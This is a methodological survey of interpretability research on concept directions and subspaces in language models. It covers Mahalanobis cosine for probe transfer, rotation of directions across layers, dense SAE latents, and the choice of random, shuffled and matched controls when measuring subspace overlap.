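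Suppose target activations vary independently along two axes, with a variance of 100 on the first and 1 on the second. Let w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because the axis on which they agree accounts for most of the variation. The Mahalanobis cosine can also be lower than the ordinary one. The vectors (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98 but a Mahalanobis cosine of exactly 0.

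Across the pairs of domains, a straight-line fit using the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in the transferred probe's AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This undermines low ordinary cosines as evidence that truth is orthogonal across tasks.

### Does the measure explain transfer or restate it?

The Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. A probe's score for an activation h is w·h plus a constant, so the covariance between the two probes' scores is w_AᵀΣw_B. Dividing this by the scores' standard deviations gives the formula above. Since w_B classifies the target data well, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of w_B will usually classify it well too.

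*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) derives the relationship mathematically. Let s be the distance between the average scores that w_A gives the two target classes, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the classes are the same size and the scores in each are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If w_B is the best linear probe and separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine approaches s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities then depend only on s.

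| Separation s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.89 |

Both curves flatten in similar ways as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. The expression s/√(4 + s²) is also a standard formula for the correlation between a score and a label with two equally common values. In this limit, the Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true labels. AUROC also measures how well those scores match the labels, so the two measures would be closely related even if truth had no particular geometry in the model.

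Experiments by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte support this reading. R² was above 0.93 in all eight conditions, including a set of tasks as different as judging sentiment, sorting texts by topic and answering commonsense questions. For that set, R² was 0.936, compared with 0.057 for the ordinary cosine. The relationship holds even where there is no reason to expect a common concept, so a high R² across truth datasets isn't evidence of a shared truth subspace.

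The theory also assumes that w_B separates the target classes very well. The researchers report separations above 20 for every dataset, but they computed them on the same half of the data they used to estimate the covariance. For the smallest truth dataset, which has 371 examples, that half is about 185 points, and so few points in 8,192 dimensions can usually be split perfectly even with random labels. The reported separations therefore probably overstate how well the probes separate new examples. The measured AUROCs come from the other half of the data, so the empirical relationship doesn't depend on the separation estimates.

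Using the measure requires labelled target data to train w_B, and anyone with those labels could compute the AUROC directly. The measure does little to explain why transfer fails. It is more useful as a correction to the ordinary cosine, because it ignores differences between probes that don't affect their scores. It can't replace subspace overlap, though, because two perpendicular weight vectors can have a Mahalanobis cosine close to 1 and still have different effects when used for steering.

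### A general direction or a combination of separate ones

The best evidence for a general truth direction is the probe trained on all domains, but that probe could succeed even if the domains share no truth feature. Suppose a model represents truth only along direction a in domain A, and only along a perpendicular direction b in domain B. If activations in A hardly vary along b, and activations in B hardly vary along a, the probe a + b works almost perfectly in both domains. A researcher who tested only those two domains would conclude that a + b is a general truth direction.

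A probe that combines features becomes less accurate when the directions it doesn't need for a given domain are noisy. If ten domains each had a separate truth direction, and all ten directions were equally noisy everywhere, adding them would divide the separation s by √10. A probe with an AUROC of 0.998 in its own domain would fall to 0.81. Ying and colleagues trained on ten datasets and saw no such loss, which is evidence against separate directions that are equally noisy everywhere. Their result doesn't rule out features that are active in only some domains, such as a feature for giving in to a user, which probably varies little among plain statements about triangles.

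To explain why the general direction detects truth but fails to steer the model, the researchers suggest that it may be a superposition, or weighted sum, of domain-specific directions. Azizian and colleagues found that joint training did about as well as adding up separate probes, which is consistent with this explanation.

Kumar argues that deception needs several dimensions because a probe limited to the first principal component of the activations had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while one using five components exceeded 0.90. However, a linear probe on the full activations also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998. The experiment shows that the useful direction isn't the one with the most variance, but it doesn't show whether that direction represents one feature or a sum of several.

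Testing on a domain absent from the training data would distinguish the two accounts better, since a sum of known features shouldn't help with a new domain. Most results so far count against a general direction. Azizian and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply on every task they left out of training, and the probe trained on four types of truth still performed poorly on sycophantic lies. von Klinski and colleagues had more success with a linear probe trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions. It performed best overall on the role-played falsehoods and passed the tests for likelihood, private belief and compliance. A more general direction may therefore exist but be hard to find in the usual training data, where truth almost always coincides with doing what the user asked.

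## Whether a subspace persists from layer to layer, 2025–2026

The studies of truth and refusal mostly pick one layer and change the topic, task or language. One can instead keep the texts the same and compare layers. This comparison matters in practice because anyone who fits a direction at layer 15 and uses it to steer layer 20 assumes that it represents the same thing at both layers. Earlier evidence was thin. Gender directions in BERT stayed similar from layer to layer, but there was no control for how far any difference between words would persist. Refusal directions in Bashkir and Tajik were most similar to the English one at different depths.

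### What addition allows

Averaging is a linear operation, so the difference in means follows the same rule as the residual stream. If D_ℓ is the difference in means at layer ℓ, then

D_ℓ = D_(ℓ−1) + W_ℓ

where W_ℓ is the same difference computed on what layer ℓ adds. Like anything else in the stream, the old difference stays until a layer cancels it, which is the main reason to expect persistence.

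The direction can still change a great deal. Later layers may add a much larger difference along new directions, making the old difference a minor part of the total. If the additions are perpendicular to the old difference and w times as long, the cosine between the old and new directions is 1/√(1 + w²), which is 0.71 for w = 1 and 0.32 for w = 3. A layer may also cancel the old difference while writing a new one, which is a true rotation. Attention may also copy the information to another token, and later layers may then not use the copy at the original token.

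A low cosine between D_10 and D_20 can therefore mean either that the old component is gone or that newer ones outweigh it. The length of D_20 along D_10 would distinguish these cases, because it shrinks only if some layer cancels the old component. If the component is intact, a probe fitted at layer 10 may keep working at layer 20, provided the activations haven't become noisier along its direction. But an intact component can still lose influence, because each block rescales the activation to a standard length before reading it. If the whole vector triples in length, a component of constant size has roughly a third of its former effect.

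### Seventeen concepts in 29 models

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the largest comparison of single concepts across layers. It covers 17 concepts, including plurality, formality, sentiment, deception and urgency, in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, for a total of 493 concept-model combinations. For each concept, 14 language models wrote about 250 pairs of passages on the same topic, one expressing the concept and one not. Human raters found that for moral valence, causation and deception, many of the second passages expressed the opposite instead. Henry recorded the activation at the last token of each passage, computed the difference in means between the two sets of passages at every layer, and scaled it to length one.

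The comparison is between the two ends of a band of layers. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) defines these bands, or zones, using a separation score, which is the distance between the two class averages divided by the typical spread within a class. The score usually rises and falls more than once across the layers. Each rise and fall, from one low point to the next, is a zone, and together the zones cover every layer. A combination had 2.21 zones on average.

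The directions at a zone's first and last layers had a mean cosine of 0.285 (median 0.292), and 91.5% of combinations were below 0.5. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B. The directions for formality and credibility rotated least, but no concept had a mean cosine above 0.5. The largest change between neighbouring layers was equivalent, on average, to an angle of about 52°.

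A cosine of 0.285 means that about 8% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. That is little for a concept that supposedly has one direction, but far above chance, since random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.02. By the formula above, the cosine would also be 0.285 if later layers left the original difference unchanged and added a perpendicular one 3.4 times as long. Henry scales every direction to length one before comparing, which discards the lengths needed to distinguish this case from a true rotation. In either case, a direction taken from the start of a zone is a poor estimate of the one at its end.

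The cosines are also absolute values, so a complete reversal counts as no change. Henry argues that the sign only reflects which class we call positive, but that choice is the same at every layer. If a direction reversed between layers 10 and 20, a probe trained at layer 10 would mislabel every example at layer 20. The truth directions for negated statements show that reversals occur between contexts, but we don't know how many occur between layers.

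### The reliability value of 0.970

To allow for sampling noise, Henry measured a reliability ceiling by splitting a concept's text pairs into two halves, computing the difference in means on each half at the same layer, and taking the cosine between the two results. In seven models from six families, the average cosine ranged from 0.966 to 0.975, with an overall mean of 0.970. Compared with that mean, 0.285 looks like a very large rotation.

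The true ceiling is slightly higher than 0.970 in one respect, because each half contains only about 125 pairs, while the directions in the main result use all 250. Henry fits the agreement between halves as 1/(1 + c/n), where n is the number of pairs and c is a constant for the model. On that curve, 0.970 at 125 pairs implies about 0.985 at 250. A more serious problem is that the 0.970 comes only from the layer where the classes are furthest apart. The main result involves the first layer of each zone, where the classes are closer together and the estimate is noisier, so the ceiling there is probably lower. Henry acknowledges the mismatch but did not measure a ceiling for the first layer.

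If the true direction never moved, the expected cosine between two noisy estimates, one from each layer, would be about √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities at the two layers. With r₂ = 0.970, a cosine of 0.285 requires r₁ to be about 0.08. Noise alone could therefore produce the result only if two estimates from the first layer of a zone were almost unrelated to each other.

That is hard to believe for most layers. It is easier to believe for a model's first layer, where 493 of the 1,091 zones begin because the zones cover the whole depth. At that point the last token has taken in the passage through only one attention block. If the passage ends with a full stop, the activation mostly represents the full stop, whatever came before it, and the difference in means may be largely noise. Some of the reported rotation could then come from information about the concept reaching the last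 token, rather than from a change in the concept's direction. Reporting the zones that start deeper in the model separately would show how much of the rotation this explains.

Estimating both directions from the same texts also biases the cosine between them upward, because the residual stream carries sampling noise from one layer to the next. A cleaner design would estimate the first direction on half of the texts and the last on the other half, then divide the cosine by √(r₁r₂).

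The ceiling is low for Gemma 2 2B, where the two halves agreed at only 0.760. Henry estimates that the model needs about 15 times as many text pairs as GPT-2 for the same stability. A trained probe separates unseen examples with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999, so the concepts are present, but the differences between matched passages are spread over many more dimensions than in other models. Deleting the estimated direction left the concept as readable as before (an AUROC of about 0.95), whereas the same deletion in GPT-2 cut the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.64.

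Noise in the estimated direction explains the result nearly as well as the idea that concepts in this model occupy several dimensions. On Henry's curve, an estimate from 250 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.91 with the true direction. Deleting the estimated direction would leave about 40% of the class difference, which may be enough for a new probe to separate the classes.

### How the division into zones affects the result

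The mean of 0.285 also depends on where the zones begin and end. If a direction turns by 10° from each layer to the next, always within one plane, it turns three times in a zone of four layers, so the cosine between its first and last layers is cos 30°, or 0.87. In a zone of nine layers in the same model, it turns eight times, and the cosine is cos 80°, or 0.17.

As this example predicts, zones that spanned more layers tended to have lower cosines (correlation −0.53). Settings that merged two small hills into one would therefore lower the average, but Henry did not test how sensitive the result is to such settings. Weighting also affects the average, which is 0.285 when each combination of concept and model counts equally and 0.342 when each zone does.

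The largest change at a single layer is a more robust statistic, since its correlation with the length of the zone is only −0.07. But it is hard to compare across models of different depth, because a model with fewer layers has to do more in each. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a right angle, the average change per layer was 0.586 in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and 0.118 in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. A table of cosines between every pair of layers would not depend on zones.

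### Whether the direction settles

Henry describes the direction as settling at the end of a zone. To test this, the paper compares the direction at the zone's last layer with the direction at the next layer. The mean cosine over all zones was 0.906, but this average includes zones with no next layer. For every concept, one zone ends at the model's final layer, so the calculation compares the direction with itself and gives exactly 1. There are 493 such zones. Among the other 598, the mean was 0.828, an angle of about 34°, and only about half exceeded 0.85.

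That is steadier than a typical step inside a zone, which has a cosine of about 0.7. But the next layer is in another zone, where the direction starts turning again. If every later step kept a cosine of 0.828 and turned towards a new dimension, the cosine with the "settled" direction would be 0.39 after five layers. Henry did not measure whether the direction persists to the output and makes no claim about it.

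Intervention experiments don't show that the end of a zone is special either. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that deleting the direction just after a zone suppressed the concept much more than deleting it at another layer of similar depth. The second version, from August, withdrew this claim because the earlier test had deleted directions at several layers in one condition and at only one layer in the other. When both conditions used the same number of layers, deleting the settled directions suppressed the concept more in 53.3% of the 493 combinations, which is indistinguishable from chance.

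In another intervention, Henry tested whether early and late directions are related. Henry deleted a concept's direction in only the earlier zones of three models, then measured the separation between the classes at the end of the deepest zone. The separation fell in 37 of 42 cases, by 15% to 40% on average depending on the model. Information can evidently pass from an early direction to a late one even where the two point differently. It is unclear how common this is, because a companion analysis of 28 models found such a dependence in only 17.6% of 850 pairs of zones, and Henry does not resolve the conflict.

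If directions keep turning, one fixed vector should steer poorly in the layers where they turn most. Henry mentions a small pilot that fits this prediction. In the deep layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single sentiment direction had almost no effect, while a separate direction for each layer had the strongest effect of any method tried. The pilot covered one concept in one model, and nobody independently checked whether the model's text stayed coherent at the strongest setting.

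### A plane can stay while the direction turns

All these figures concern single directions, and a direction can turn without leaving the subspace that contains it. Suppose a concept has two perpendicular directions at layer 10, e1 and e2, perhaps from two kinds of sentence. By layer 20 both have turned by φ = 73.4° within their plane. Each now has a cosine of 0.285 with its former self, the same as Henry's average. With the old directions as the columns of U and the new ones as the columns of V,

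UᵀV = [cos φ, −sin φ; sin φ, cos φ]

This is a rotation matrix, so its singular values are all 1. Both principal angles are therefore 0° and the overlap is 1. Someone using cosine alone would conclude that the concept had nearly vanished, even though its subspace is unchanged.

The same cosine is compatible with an almost complete change of subspace. Let e3 and e4 be two further perpendicular directions.

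| Directions at layer 20 | Cosine of the first direction with e1 | Principal angles | Overlap | Share of the layer-20 signal removed by deleting the layer-10 plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both turned by 73.4° within the plane | 0.285 | 0°, 0° | 1 | all |
| 0.285 e1 + 0.959 e3 and 0.285 e2 + 0.959 e4 | 0.285 | 73.4°, 73.4° | 0.08 | 8% |
| e1 and e3 | 1 | 0°, 90° | 0.5 | half |

In the last row, the cosine indicates perfect persistence even though the concept has lost one of its two original dimensions. The final column gives a practical test: erasing the old plane from the later activations. If the plane has persisted, this removes the whole signal, no matter how far the directions within the plane have rotated.

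Truth is the obvious concept to test for a subspace that persists across layers, because the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw could have happened within one fixed plane. To check this, researchers would have to fit a plane at each of several layers and compute the principal angles between the planes.

Henry's data could be used, without a new experiment, to test whether the direction keeps turning within one plane or turns into a new dimension at each layer. Three successive turns of 30° within one plane add up to 90°, so the first and last directions have a cosine of 0. If each turn goes into a new dimension, the cosines multiply to 0.866³, or about 0.65, and the four directions span four dimensions rather than two. Counting the large singular values of a matrix of these directions would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

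The arrangement of several concepts may also persist when none of their directions do. Henry cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the geometry of 171 emotion concepts was stable, particularly from the early-middle layers to the late ones. If stability here means that similar emotions stay close together and dissimilar ones far apart, the whole arrangement could rotate from layer to layer and keep its shape, but it would not necessarily span the same subspace.

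### Dense features in Gemma 2 2B

Work on sparse autoencoders provides a true comparison of subspaces across layers. Each feature, or latent, of a sparse autoencoder has its own direction in the language model's activations and should respond to few tokens, but some respond to a large share of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense latents are an artifact of the autoencoder's training. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace that the dense latents span and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned hardly any dense latents. Removing the span of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect, so the dense signals seem to come from the language model rather than from the autoencoder's training.

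The researchers then took the latents active on more than 20% of tokens at each layer and computed the principal angles between their spans for every pair of layers. They summarise each pair by its median angle. Three groups of layers emerged:

- layers 0 to 4, which share one subspace
- layers 10 to 22, which share another
- the last few layers, which differ sharply from everything before them

A lower threshold of 10% gave the same groups with less overlap. Since each layer has a separately trained autoencoder, the agreement within a group can't come from fitting the layers together. This is good evidence that a subspace of several dimensions can persist through half the depth of a model, and that it can be replaced.

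As a control, Sun and colleagues drew 100 non-dense latents at random from each layer and found median angles near 90° for every pair of layers. But each autoencoder has about 16,000 latents, so even if two layers had exactly the same set, two random draws of 100 would share fewer than one latent on average, and the angles would still be large. The control therefore shows that the dense subspaces overlap more than arbitrary ones do, but not that dense features persist better than other features. Matching each non-dense latent with its closest counterpart in the other layer would test that.

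The median angle can also be small when much of the subspace has changed. If two layers have ten principal angles, six of 0° and four of 90°, the median is 0° although four of the ten dimensions are new. The dense subspace also mixes several concepts. It contains signals for the position in a sentence, paragraph or text, for whether a word carries much meaning, for how uncertain the next prediction is, and for the first letter of the next token. The mix changes with depth. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent only before layer 10, and those for first letters become dense only at the last layer. The three groups of layers may therefore reflect which signals are present more than how any one signal changes. Fewer than half of the dense latents have an explanation.

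In the stable middle layers, Sun and colleagues found directions whose meaning seems to depend on the text. Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions along a single line. One pair at layer 12 appeared to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along lines like these and asked a second model which end of the line each continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that steered best, the second model was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents.

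The researchers concede that some unidentified abstract property could explain all the uses of such a line. If there is no such property, the line persists across layers while what it represents changes with context, and a researcher who computed only principal angles would still call it shared.

### Two tasks at each layer, or one task across layers

Plots of overlap against depth often show how similar two contexts are at each layer, rather than how similar one context's subspace is from layer to layer. Neither kind of similarity implies the other. Two tasks might share a plane at every layer while that plane moves to new dimensions each time, giving an overlap of 1 between tasks and 0 between layers. Or each task might keep its own separate plane throughout, giving an overlap of 0 between tasks and 1 between layers. For instance, the cosine between refusal directions for harmful and self-referential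 questions rose between layers 12 and 20 of a small Gemma model, but this does not show whether either direction stayed the same across those layers.

Feucht and colleagues compared subspaces across four tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, involving months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. They trained the subspaces on their causal effect at the last token of the prompt, separately for each task and layer, and measured similarity between tasks at each layer by the mean cosine of the principal angles. For the subspaces that hold the answer, similarity rose around layers 16 to 20, well above that of 1,000 pairs of random rank-16 subspaces. The subspaces for the starting item and for the number to add also overlapped above chance just before the MLP at layer 18. This supports a mechanism common to the four tasks, but because the comparisons were made within each layer, the subspace at layer 16 could be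 quite different from the one at layer 20.

The random pairs are an easy baseline to beat. To stabilise training, Feucht and colleagues started each subspace inside the principal components that explain at least 90% of the variance, and those components are probably few. There are only 98 different weekday prompts, so their centred activations at one layer span at most 97 dimensions. Two random rank-16 subspaces within the same 100 dimensions would have an expected overlap of 0.16, compared with 0.004 in the full space. However, this starting point should raise the similarity at all layers, so it doesn't easily explain a peak in the middle layers.

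The peak may partly reflect when the information arrives. The number to add reaches the last token only at about layer 15, and the starting item arrives later still. In earlier layers, that position contains neither, so the training procedure returns a more or less arbitrary subspace. Low similarity between tasks in those layers is therefore not evidence that the tasks use different subspaces there.

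One result from the same experiments compares a single variable, the starting month, across depth. Swapping the month succeeded 93% of the time just before the MLP at layer 18, but the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower just after it. Rotation can't explain the drop, because Feucht and colleagues trained new subspaces after the MLP, and these would have captured the month in its new directions, at least if it still fit into eight dimensions.

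The month may still be in the residual stream. The MLP only adds to the stream, so unless its output happened to cancel the month exactly, a probe could probably still read it. But by then the model had computed the sum of the two inputs, and later layers used that sum. A concept subspace can thus remain readable after it has stopped affecting the output, and neither cosines nor principal angles would detect the difference.

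## What counts as chance: random, shuffled and matched controls, 2025–2026

Random subspaces of a residual stream barely overlap, so two estimated subspaces can overlap more than random ones for reasons unrelated to the concept. Both may contain a direction along which all activations vary, or the researchers may have fitted both to the same texts or to similar labels.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, report a typical random baseline. They trained two probes on models answering multiple-choice questions, one to predict the correct option and one to predict the option the model would choose. Each probe has a weight vector for every option, and they compared the subspaces spanned by the two sets of vectors. In residual streams of about 4,000 dimensions, the mean principal angle between random subspaces of the same rank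 was about 88.7°. The two probes' subspaces were 60° to 80° apart in the middle layers and nearly 90° apart in later ones.

The cosine of 80° is 0.17, more than seven times the cosine of 88.7°. This excess is hard to explain because both probes have the same training label whenever the model answers correctly, which happened on 33% to 59% of questions in the three benchmarks used for this comparison. Two probes trained on the same activations and many of the same labels will be similar regardless of how the model handles knowledge and choice. A better control would replace the model's choices with random ones that match the correct answer as often as the model's do.

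### When a few directions hold most of the variance

Activations vary far more along some directions than others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that, in the middle layers of ten models, the first principal component accounted for from 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper attributes this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early MLPs write these values, and attention heads in later layers attend heavily to the tokens that carry them.

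A dominant direction can easily enter an estimated concept subspace because a difference in means computed from a limited number of texts contains sampling error, which is largest where the activations vary most. If two otherwise unrelated planes both contain the dominant direction, their overlap is at least 0.5, about 1,000 times the overlap expected between random planes in 4,096 dimensions. Trained probes are less prone to this problem because fitting usually reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot within each class.

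Leaving out the first token cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen-2.5-7B was still 99.7%. A study that uses only the last token may therefore avoid a dominant first component in Llama, but not necessarily in Qwen.

A dominant direction can also hide agreement between training runs. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and identified the 50 features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of these features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Many sets of features can add up to the same dominant component, and each run had learned a different set. When they removed that component before training, the share of important features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the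 affected models. These results concern individual features, but they show that removing a dominant direction can raise a similarity score as well as lower it.

Dominant directions also distort comparisons between languages. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) applied four measures of sharing to 21 models, using the same sentences translated into ten languages (*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*). One measure keeps only the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, then counts the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. In Qwen3-8B, only two components held that much variance at the layer with the most apparent sharing. The measure gave a score of 0.90 there, but it had discarded the directions that held most of the information about a text's language.

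XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English, both scored only 0.03 on the same measure. Yet after training on English tasks, XGLM had an average accuracy of 0.55 in other languages, compared with 0.41 for OPT. On a measure based on each token's nearest neighbours in the full space, XGLM scored 0.44 and OPT 0.15. Across all 21 models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance in other languages.

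Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting two figures alongside any measure of sharing, the average cosine between random activations and the number of components needed to hold 98% of the variance. Both are necessary because models with the same average cosine can differ in how concentrated their variance is. Random activations in OPT-6.7B had an average cosine of 0.99, as in Qwen3-8B, but OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 components to reach 98% of the variance. A large offset common to all activations raises every cosine. Subtracting the mean removes that offset but does not spread out variance that is concentrated in two directions.

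### A control that keeps the sizes of the displacements

The choice of control matters most visibly in a comparison between models, not between layers or contexts. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, asked whether different models are sensitive to the same changes in their output. The comparison works as follows:

1. In each model, take the six directions in the final activation along which a small push changes the next-word probabilities most. These are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix called the output Fisher information.
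2. For each direction, record how much the push changes the probability of every word. The result is a table with one row per word and six columns.
3. Compute the overlap between the spans of the columns from two models. The rows refer to the same words, so this is possible even though the models' activations have no common coordinates.

The overlap between models from different families was 0.698. Picozzi compared it with two controls. The first shuffles the words, so that each word receives another word's row, and gives an overlap of 0.025. The second keeps the length of each word's row but points the row in a random direction within the six columns, which preserves how far each word's probability moves but destroys the pattern of which words move together. It gives an overlap of 0.636.

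The second value is high because a few probable words account for much of the change in probability. In an extreme case, the probabilities of only seven words might change. Those changes must sum to zero, so they can vary in only six independent directions, and the top six directions of any two such models would span the same subspace. Real models are less extreme, but two models that give high probabilities to the same words will still have a high overlap.

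The remaining overlap is 0.063 (95% interval 0.056 to 0.070), or about 9% of the original. The measured value lies 69% of the way from the shuffled control to a perfect score of 1, but only 17% of the way from the matched control to 1. The remaining overlap is concentrated in the most influential directions. In a separate set of prompts built from templates, it fell from 0.080 for the first five directions to 0.013 beyond the ninetieth.

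The other 91% is a real similarity between the models, but it lies in the words to which they assign high probability. Comparing those probabilities directly would reveal it without any subspace.

The same control could be adapted to compare one model's concept subspaces in two contexts. Researchers would write each subspace in terms of the principal components of the activations, keep the size of each component's contribution, and randomise the rest. An overlap well above this control would show that the subspaces share more than their use of the same high-variance components.

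Picozzi also shows that the chance value depends on the measure. Permuting the contexts so that they no longer match between models should remove all agreement. After permutation, the rank correlation between the models' tables of distances fell to 0.001, but centred kernel alignment was still 0.316. A raw centred kernel alignment score of 0.4 would therefore be only slightly above chance.

### Unrelated and related concepts

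Another control replaces the random subspace with one estimated for a different concept. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) estimated subspaces for 108 quantities involved in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as digits, carries and partial products. They read the activations at the equals sign in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B.

For each quantity, they averaged the activations for each value and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. They kept a direction only if the differences along it exceeded those in 99% of 1,000 random reassignments of the values. At least one direction passed this permuted-label test, which guards against fitting noise, in 89% of the estimates.

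A subspace can pass the test without being specific to one quantity. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of pairs of quantities had subspaces that were more closely aligned than random subspaces of the same ranks. The comparison used only the smallest principal angle, so one shared direction could be enough for a pair to count as aligned, although the median rank was nine. Some overlap is unavoidable because the quantities are related. In 23 × 17 = 391, the partial product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the final digit, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe for the final digit might therefore be detecting the partial product.

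To test whether a concept's geometric shape came from related quantities, Kumar and colleagues listed those quantities in advance, projected out their subspaces, and fitted the shape again. The shape was usually a helix of varying radius, and the evidence for it over a smooth curve became stronger after the removal in only 19% of 1,330 cases. In the other cases, the shape seemed to come at least partly from related quantities. This criterion is strict, since a shape that survives in a slightly weaker form still fails. Even so, the result shows that a comparison with random subspaces provides little evidence about which concept a subspace represents.

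Nadaf's persona subspaces hold up better when compared with other concepts. Their overlap between subject areas was 0.513, lower than that of the writing-style subspaces, but this doesn't count against a shared persona subspace, because style may be shared even more. The relevant test is whether persona in one subject area overlaps more with persona in another than with other concepts.

Nadaf combined the four areas into one rank-8 subspace for each concept. Persona had an overlap of 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic. The 0.513 is well above both values, which are a much stricter baseline than the 0.0016 expected for random subspaces of that rank. The comparison isn't exact, because the combined subspaces have a different rank and contain less noise than the single-area ones. Comparing persona in medicine with style in finance would avoid both problems.

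Processing steps can also create similarity. Nadaf compared how three fine-tuned versions of a model had shifted its activations, after subtracting a component common to all three. The shifts had a similarity of 0.90, against a theoretical chance value of 0.014. But random modifications of the model had a similarity of 0.11 after the same subtraction, because subtracting one direction from several vectors leaves the remainders correlated.

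### Equal rank is not an equal intervention

The same problem affects experiments that delete a subspace. A random rank-4 subspace of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream contains, on average, 0.08% of an activation's squared length. A subspace estimated from activations usually contains much more. If it contains 4%, deleting it removes fifty times as much as deleting the random one, so a difference in the results could come from the size of the change rather than the choice of directions.

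In Nadaf's main experiment, fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful. Projecting the persona subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of equal rank left it at 27.5%. Nadaf concedes that this control matches the rank, the layers and the operation but not the share of the residual stream that the subspace carries, and did not run a control matched for that share.

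Other results suggest that the deletion didn't simply damage the model. The average coherence score of its answers rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100. The deletion worked equally well after Nadaf removed the subspace's overlap with the direction for the model's usual assistant character. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was supposed to learn. These results don't show whether deleting another subspace that carried as much of the activation would have had the same effect.

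The size of a change is easier to match when adding a vector than in deletion, because the researcher chooses the vector's length. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised the rate of harmful answers to 45.4% at the highest strength that kept answers coherent. Random vectors of the same length produced no harmful answers. This is a better control than the one for deletion, but a vector for an unrelated concept would be a stricter test, since most random directions may have little effect on later layers.

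For deletion, researchers could build a matched control by first measuring how much of the activations' squared length lies in the concept subspace. They could then draw random combinations of the leading principal components until they find a subspace of the same rank that contains as much. Or they could scale down the deletion of the concept subspace until it changes the activations no more than deleting a random subspace does, as Khan and colleagues did for emotions.

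### A worked test with invented numbers

Suppose we want to know whether a model uses the same subspace for emotion in letters and in film dialogue. All the numbers here are invented. We collect 1,000 texts of each kind, with 200 for each of five emotions, and split each collection in half. Every estimate uses one half, so all are about equally noisy. To estimate a subspace, we average the activations for each emotion and subtract the overall average. The five resulting vectors sum to zero, so they span four dimensions.

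The overlap between letters and dialogue is 0.30, about 300 times the value for random subspaces in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The table shows how the other controls change the interpretation.

| Comparison | Invented overlap | Claim that a value near 0.30 would overturn |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces of the full space | 0.001 | The two subspaces are aligned at all |
| Random subspaces drawn from the activation covariance | 0.11 | They share more than the dominant directions |
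| Emotion subspaces refitted with permuted labels | 0.12 | The overlap depends on the emotion labels |
| Emotion in one context, weekday in the other | 0.21 | The shared part is specific to emotion |
| Two halves of the same context | 0.60 | The contexts use partly different subspaces |

Subspaces estimated from the two halves of the letters have an overlap of 0.62, and those from the two halves of the dialogue 0.58, so identical subspaces would score about 0.60 instead of 1. The measured overlap between letters and dialogue is 0.30, well below this split-half ceiling, which suggests that the subspaces differ. If the ceiling had been 0.32, the same 0.30 would have been consistent with a single subspace and a lot of noise.

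We randomly permute the five emotion labels across the texts in each context, refit both subspaces, and repeat this 1,000 times. The overlap averages 0.12 and never exceeds 0.16, so the fitting procedure alone is very unlikely to produce an overlap of 0.30.

Shuffling labels as a control needs care when the data are matched pairs. If we stack the pair differences as rows of a matrix D and take principal components without centring, swapping the labels within a pair only reverses the sign of a row, which leaves DᵀD and its components unchanged. Every such permutation would reproduce the measured overlap exactly, so the test could not detect even a real effect.

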